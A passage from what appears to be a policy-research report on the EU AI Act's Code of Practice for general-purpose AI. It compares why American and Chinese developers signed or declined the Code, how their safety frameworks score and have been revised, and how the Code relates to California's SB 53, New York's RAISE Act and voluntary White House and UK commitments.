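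Two researchers then labelled the 3,332 matches independently, agreed on 96 percent of them and settled the rest together. They discarded more than half, many because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. This left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 changes. Of the two million model cards, 1,012 (about one in 2,000) mentioned the Act.

About 81 percent of the 1,394 cards contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners asserted that they complied, while others told users that compliance was up to them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that such statements focus on who is responsible and include little about how anyone complies. Nine cards included a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. Users alleged violations in fifteen discussions, but one user had started ten of them. Others reported that user for spam in three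 cases.

These figures show that few open developers refer to the Act where their users would look first. They don't show how many comply, because a developer can publish a copyright policy without naming the Act, or name the Act and ignore it. Most of the two million cards probably describe small or lightly modified models whose owners have few duties or none, so one in 2,000 understates attention among the companies the Act affects most. The study has no earlier count for comparison. It also can't show whether Chinese developers pay less attention to the Act than others, because it doesn't separate developers by country and excludes text in other languages, including Chinese.

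Two of the study's examples show more about the reach of EU rules. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, said they had taken the Act's transparency duties into account, although Switzerland is outside the EU. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, retired them partly to prepare for the Act. This change of conduct affects users everywhere, though people who had already downloaded the models could keep them. So EU law can influence open developers outside the EU, at least those with closer ties to Europe.

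### Beijing as an alternative explanation

Chinese rules and politics could also explain why these companies have not signed. The main evidence comes from a different code, on labelling AI-generated content. By early August 2026 about 190 organisations had signed it, including Meta, and Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among them, according to Huxiu. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, so Chinese developers had already done some of the work. The effort of complying is therefore a weak explanation for their absence from that code.

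Zhang Ying, who wrote the Huxiu article, suggests that Chinese developers face pressure from both sides. If they sign and promote open models in Europe, the Chinese government may restrict the export of their weights sooner. If they don't sign, the EU may examine them case by case. China has proposed keeping its most sensitive models at home, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. China's regulator is also reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). A Chinese company might therefore hesitate to send the AI Office detailed reports. China's Data Security Law already forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without approval, and it could cover such reports.

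The timing weakens this explanation. The investigation became public in September 2026, more than a year after these companies could first sign. The Data Security Law dates from 2021, but it would affect the Act's compulsory duties as much as the Code. It also has little to do with the Copyright chapter, which a company could have signed alone, as xAI did with the safety chapter.

Chinese companies also make voluntary commitments in other settings. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association in December 2024. In 2025 Alibaba's shopping site AliExpress gave the Commission binding commitments under the Digital Services Act. Lenovo and AliExpress earn money from European customers, which supports the market-size explanation. But neither was offering Europe a technology that Beijing might want to keep at home, so their cases fit the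 political explanation too.

The EU's weak influence over DeepSeek and Moonshot is enough to explain why they didn't sign. Their best-known models are open, and signing would have brought them little. Alibaba has more European business to protect, so politics may have mattered more in its decision. But it may also have seen little need for the Code while its main models were open. The companies haven't said why they didn't sign, so their reasons remain uncertain.

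### The four tests for the Chinese developers

The models of at least four of the five companies remain available in the EU, but this is weak evidence of how much the companies value the European market. A developer that releases its model weights openly can stay without selling anything, and Europeans would still have the weights if it left. Alibaba's cloud business is a clearer case of a company choosing to stay.

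Little is known about whether the five companies meet the EU rules. They may have few obligations for their older open models until August 2027. The rules require more for closed models and models with systemic risk, and there is no public sign that the companies have met those requirements.

On the third test, open weights are extremely hard to divide by region because everyone downloads the same file. The companies can still vary the filters and terms on their own services by region.

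The fourth test cannot be applied yet, because no safety or copyright practice at any of the five developers can be traced to the Code or the Act. The clearest European effect on a Chinese developer appears in Tencent's licence, which withholds models from Europe and leaves conditions elsewhere unchanged.

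## The cases compared: European pull or company strategy

None of the seven American developers has left the EU market because of the Code, and the AI Act binds all of them. They differ in how well they seem to meet the EU rules, how far they follow the same practices elsewhere, and how much of their conduct the EU caused. The table uses public evidence to apply the four tests to each company.

| Company | Signed | In the EU market | Meets the EU rules | Same practice elsewhere | Probably due to the EU |
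|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All | Yes, with some delays | In part | Mostly, but some oversight is for the EU only | Manipulation as a risk, training summaries |
| Anthropic | All | Yes | In part | Mostly | Manipulation as a risk, training summaries |
| Google | All | Yes | In part | One framework, but reports go only to the AI Office | Manipulation threshold, part of the testing |
| Microsoft | All | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing clear |
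| Amazon | All | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing clear |
| xAI | Safety chapter | Yes | Unclear, no public risk tiers | One framework, some local filters | Choice of main risks, training summaries |
| Meta | Nothing | Yes, after earlier exclusions | Unclear | Mostly | Training summaries, one review clause |
| Five Chinese developers | Nothing | Most models available | Little known | Same open weights everywhere | Nothing clear |

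Signing the Code makes little difference to most of these results. The main exception is harmful manipulation, which four signatories of the safety chapter have added to a public framework but Meta has not.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether AI rules can be confined to Europe. One side argues that they easily can, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full documentation. The other side argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so adapting them to each market would cost too much. The results on practice elsewhere partly support both sides. OpenAI and Google do confine reports or oversight to Europe, but there is no public sign that any company tests a separate model for European customers.

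### Which circumstances match the split

Four circumstances could explain why the companies made different choices in July 2025. The next table shows roughly how they applied to each company at the time. It omits the Chinese developers because there is too little evidence about their reasons.

| Company | Copyright claims over training | Open release | European business customers | Relations with Washington |
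|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sued by authors and newspapers | No recent models | Many | Close |
| Anthropic | Sued by authors | None | Many | Strained over state AI laws |
| Google | Sued by authors and artists | Smaller models | Many | Cooperative |
| Microsoft | Sued together with OpenAI | Smaller models | Many | Cooperative |
| Amazon | No prominent case over its own models | No leading models | Many | Cooperative |
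| xAI | Sued over books later | An older model | Few | Uncertain after Musk's break with Trump |
| Meta | Sued by authors | Leading models | Hardly any | Close |

The split between developers best matches how many European business customers they had. The five companies that signed everything had many, and such customers need documentation for their own compliance. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness and found that those selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the rest. IBM, which came first with 95 points, and Writer, which was also in the top three, signed the Code.

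Copyright litigation doesn't explain which companies signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were all defending copyright lawsuits and still signed the Copyright chapter. Publishing model weights may help explain Meta's refusal, but not xAI's, because xAI's newest models were closed. Mistral also publishes model weights, but it signed in full. Political ties don't explain the difference either, since OpenAI signed and was about as close to the Trump administration as Meta was.

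Seven companies are too few to separate these factors statistically. If chance alone decided which two of the seven had few business customers, it would pick xAI and Meta once in 21 times. That sounds like strong evidence, but someone who tries four unrelated factors of this kind has a much better chance of finding at least one perfect match:

1 − (20/21)⁴ ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent

The chance is even higher if someone chooses the factors after seeing who signed. The factors also overlap. Meta had leading open models and hardly any business customers, so its refusal fits either explanation equally well.

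### Whether signatories have better frameworks

If signing reflects or produces better safety practice, the signatories' published frameworks should be stronger than those of non-signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a French research organisation. It used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each, a framework could score from 0 percent, for not mentioning the subject, to 100 percent, for exemplary commitments. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas.

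The last column of the table uses the collection of framework versions in Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, which runs to September 2026.

| Developer | Signed the Code | Total | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | New version since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | Yes |
| OpenAI | All | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | No, but a separate legal framework |
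| G42 | No | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | No |
| Meta | No | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | All | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | Yes |
| Microsoft | All | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | Yes |
| Amazon | All | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | No |
| xAI | Safety chapter | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | Yes, twice |
| NVIDIA | No | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | No |
| Magic | No | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | No |
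| Naver | No | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | Yes |
| Cohere | All | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all signed in full, average about 25 percent, compared with 21 for Meta and 16 for xAI. But the lead over Meta comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta scored slightly higher than Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Cohere, a Canadian developer that also signed in full, came last.

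Most of these frameworks are older than the Code, so their scores cannot be used to measure what signing achieved. Of the seven companies' frameworks, only Google's and xAI's came out after it. The scores therefore mostly show what kind of company went on to sign. Companies also earn points for what they promise, whether or not they keep the promise or set a sensible threshold. Meta did well partly because it described concrete threat scenarios, while Google often left itself discretion. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

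Measures of openness show an equally small difference. In the transparency index, signatories scored slightly higher than other developers, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models. Meta was in the same middle group as Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Mistral, a full signatory, was in the lowest group with xAI, which scored 14. Wan and colleagues assessed models that the companies had chosen by May 2025, so these results are also weak evidence of the Code's effect.

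*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of AI models for public administration, offers a later and more useful comparison. It includes 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories' models scored 27.6 for openness on average and the others 26.3. Signatories did better on use and deployment (63 percent against 47) but worse on training data (45 percent against 51) and on computing and energy (6 percent against 17). The other group contained more open models, which probably explains part of this. Still, the Code's documentation form covers training data, computing power and energy, so signatories may be telling the AI Office about these subjects. The public has not learned more about them from signatories than from companies that didn't sign.

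### How the frameworks have changed

Comparing successive versions of the same framework avoids the problem that some companies started out ahead. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company. The table shows the revisions by those of the seven companies that have issued a new version of their main framework since the Commission published the Code.

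| Company | Revision | Weakened, removed or moved to another document | Strengthened | Newly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Microsoft | First version to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | Three revisions, August 2025 to June 2026 | 42 | 23 | 22 |
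| Meta | 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

Excluding new commitments, 78 percent of the changes made by the three full signatories weakened their commitments, compared with 65 percent for xAI and 46 percent for Meta. This is the opposite of what one would expect if signing had raised the signatories' published standards.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the Code than it looks. Anthropic accounts for most of the weakened commitments, and its commitments were more demanding to begin with. Without Anthropic, the signatories' figure falls to 60 percent. The count also weights all commitments equally, so Meta's change from not releasing a high-risk model to releasing it with safeguards counts the same as any other. AI models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, although repeated runs mostly gave the same direction for the changes.

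Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but the revised version promises this only at least every twelve. The company's list of changes describes this as an adjustment "to align with regulatory obligations". Both the Code and SB 53 require a yearly review, so it is unclear which of them Microsoft meant. If the Code was part of the reason, the EU did influence a framework that Microsoft uses worldwide, but the result was a weaker commitment, which would suggest that a legal minimum can lead companies that were doing more to cut back.

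Google's version 3.0 was also stricter in one respect and less specific in another. It added the manipulation threshold but removed a figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier version gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". Google's announcement described the new version's definitions as sharper.

Readers who rely on companies' own summaries would miss many such changes. In the eight revisions that came with some explanation, companies left out 30 percent of the changes and identified another 34 percent only vaguely. xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions. The Code requires a changelog and SB 53 requires a justification, but Zhu points out that neither requires a company to list every changed commitment. A company can therefore meet both requirements with a general description.

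Even an accurate account of a framework doesn't show whether the company follows it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessments of compliance remain limited and that there are no standard external audits.

### What companies did before the Code

Many of the measures in the safety chapter had a precedent in the industry. While the Commission was still working on the text, Stelling and a different group of researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, for passages related to the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies (*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, 2025).

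This is good evidence that most of the Code's measures were not new, but weaker evidence that companies already met them, because a passage can be relevant to a measure without committing the company to the same thing. The study did not test legal compliance, and it used a draft of the Code that was later changed.

The Code could raise standards considerably just by getting each signatory to adopt practices that other companies had already committed to. In SaferAI's scoring, a framework that combined the best commitment any of the twelve developers had made on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18. The gap was widest in governance. For example, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, although other companies had written something about it.

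The study of manipulation is an example of such a spread, as OpenAI and Google had worked on it before the Code made it compulsory. For most other practices, the public frameworks don't show companies catching up in a similar way, though the fuller versions they send to the AI Office may look different.

### A model text for two sets of rules

Similar wording in two frameworks doesn't prove that both companies worked directly from the Code, because either could have copied METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that anyone may use. METR, an American research organisation that tests frontier models, based an early version on the Code's third draft and the August 2025 version on the final safety chapter. In November it added material from SB 53, a Californian law, and a key that marks which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53, and which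 from neither.

The August text also shows how a company could fill in what the Code leaves open. In one example, a model reaches a risk tier for cyber offence if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The company must then protect the model's weights well enough to stop most attackers from stealing them.

A shared template makes it easier for a company to use one framework for both Europe and California, and it can bring the Code's terms into documents written mainly for American law. SB 53 also helps, since it requires companies to describe how they incorporate international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A company could reasonably treat the Code as a source of best practice, although it isn't a formal international standard.

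There is no public evidence of how many companies used the template. METR doesn't present it as an ideal, and would not necessarily recommend its contents if no law required them. A company that copied it could therefore have a document that follows the Code closely but adds little to safety.

### California and New York as rival causes

California and New York also regulate the largest developers, so their laws could explain some changes that seem to be responses to EU rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can explain earlier changes only if companies prepared in advance.

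| | The Code's safety chapter | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties | Binding | Binding from 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary only if needed | Published | Published |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Not listed | Not listed |
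| Independent evaluators | Normally required | Company must disclose how it uses them | As in SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

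SB 53 is useful for comparison because it applies to Meta as well as to the companies that signed the Code. If Meta and the signatories adopt the same practice, the Code is unlikely to be the only cause. One such practice is publishing a full framework, which SB 53 requires and the Code normally doesn't. Most of the companies had begun doing this before either applied. The promise to review the framework every year is harder to attribute to the Code or SB 53, because both include it.

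A practice found only among signatories is more likely to come from the Code, especially if SB 53 doesn't require it. Assessing the risk of harmful manipulation fits this description best, though the comparison depends heavily on Meta, which didn't sign the Code.

SB 53 could also discourage firm promises. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. That gives a company a reason to replace precise limits with general language, as xAI did in June 2026. But weaker commitments already made up 78 percent of the changes in revisions before SB 53 took effect, compared with 72 percent afterwards, again excluding new commitments. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the law made companies more cautious about what they promise.

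### Whether other governments copied the Code

The timing makes it unlikely that California and New York modelled their laws on the Code, which would have been a de jure Brussels effect. SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would already have required developers to publish a safety protocol. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind that bill, added the main transparency duties to his later bill, SB 53, on 9 July 2025, a day before the Commission published the Code. He presented them as recommendations from a working group that the governor had set up. New York's legislature had passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June.

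The similarities between the American laws and the Code more likely come from a common source than from direct borrowing. Companies had written safety frameworks since 2023, and many promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish them. American and European lawmakers then turned that practice into rules. American lawmakers may have borrowed from drafts of the Code, which had been public for months, but the laws are structured differently. Schwab and colleagues cite research by Gomez and others, who found that SB 53's two main concepts, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU rules.

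New York copied California rather than the EU. When the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the agreed changes brought it much closer to California's SB 53. This resembles the original California effect, in which one state's rules spread to others through legislation.

Governments outside the United States have borrowed the topics of the EU's rules more than the duties. Schwab and colleagues examined rules and policies in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one jurisdiction. They looked for provisions on four topics: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions covered at least three of the four, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. As of 30 July 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

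That duty is central to the Code's safety chapter, so its absence is strong evidence against a de jure effect in these countries. Many governments instead regulate the companies that use AI, often through authorities and reporting systems that existed before general-purpose models. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding provider duties in the sample. Adopting them could change this conclusion, although similarity alone would not prove that the duties were based on the Code.

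An article by the Washington think tank CEPA reaches a similar conclusion about the AI Act as a whole. It names Peru, Brazil and Canada as the countries closest to the European approach, but Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when the session of parliament ended. South Korea adopted some of the Act's language on risk and transparency but not its demanding pre-release checks, and it capped fines at about €21,000. The article offers three possible reasons: the Act is complicated, it came before international agreements on AI had taken shape, and companies face many of its costs before they can sell anything. The first and third also apply to the Code's safety chapter, at least for governments with few technical experts.

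### Pressure from Washington

The US government opposed the EU's approach before any company signed. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris and called for international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had urged the Commission and several European governments not to adopt the Code in its existing form. The Trump administration also raised EU technology rules in trade talks. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), the US commerce secretary did not rule out further talks about those rules after the trade deal that summer.

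Five of the seven American developers signed the whole code despite this pressure. Chatham House concludes that many companies preferred to sign rather than risk breaking the law or damaging their reputation, which supports the view that the European market has pull. But its article appeared on 6 August 2025, days after the signatures, which was too early to cover what the companies did next.

Washington may still have influenced Meta. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would work with President Trump against foreign governments that were going after American companies. A company that expects its government to defend it has less reason to seek goodwill in Brussels. But the other companies could have expected similar help, and they signed anyway.

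Pressure could also have made the Code easier to sign while it was being drafted. Some civil society groups accused the drafters and the AI Office of giving large American technology companies privileged access, and other critics thought the drafts weakened protections for fundamental rights. If lobbying did soften the text, the companies' acceptance is weaker evidence of European influence. Finding out how much the companies changed the text would require comparing the drafts with their submissions.

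### What Meta and xAI have signed elsewhere

Meta and xAI have both been willing to make some voluntary commitments. In 2024 they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which had no legal force of their own. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories.

Meta and xAI also signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, arrange outside evaluations, and have an independent board committee review their progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced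 no way to enforce it.

These promises overlap with the Code's safety chapter, especially on outside evaluation. Both companies promise little outside evaluation in their latest safety frameworks, yet both accepted it in Washington. This fits better with the idea that they want to avoid detailed duties that a regulator can use against them than with the idea that they reject outside evaluation itself.

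The White House commitment has since become more specific. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that developers should set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing these dates are unknown.

Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole EU Code but are not among the companies Duball names. The commitment followed a meeting between Trump and a small group of chief executives, so the two companies may be missing only because they did not take part in that meeting.

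The same problem affects Britain's Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises international discussions, published them on 4 December 2026 after a summit hosted by King Charles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. In *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, Constantin (2026) reports more cautiously that Ditchley named Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations whose staff worked on the text. Neither account mentions Meta or xAI.

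The absence of Meta and xAI from Ditchley's list is weak evidence about their willingness to make commitments. The list may be incomplete, and helping to write the principles isn't the same as signing them. The ten principles are also very general, stating that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that people must remain in control, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Ditchley did not intend them as a system of regulation, so a company could endorse them without changing anything.

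Meta and xAI have each accepted some European commitments with legal consequences, so a general objection to such commitments doesn't explain their refusals either. In July 2026, Meta signed the EU's labelling code, which companies can use to show compliance with binding rules. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, which has the same legal role as the Copyright chapter it refused. Legal consequences probably make both companies more selective, but the subject also matters, since xAI has resisted rules about its training data on both sides of the Atlantic. Meta's position is less clear, because it refused all three chapters but has since accepted promises in Washington that are similar to those in the safety chapter and have no legal force.
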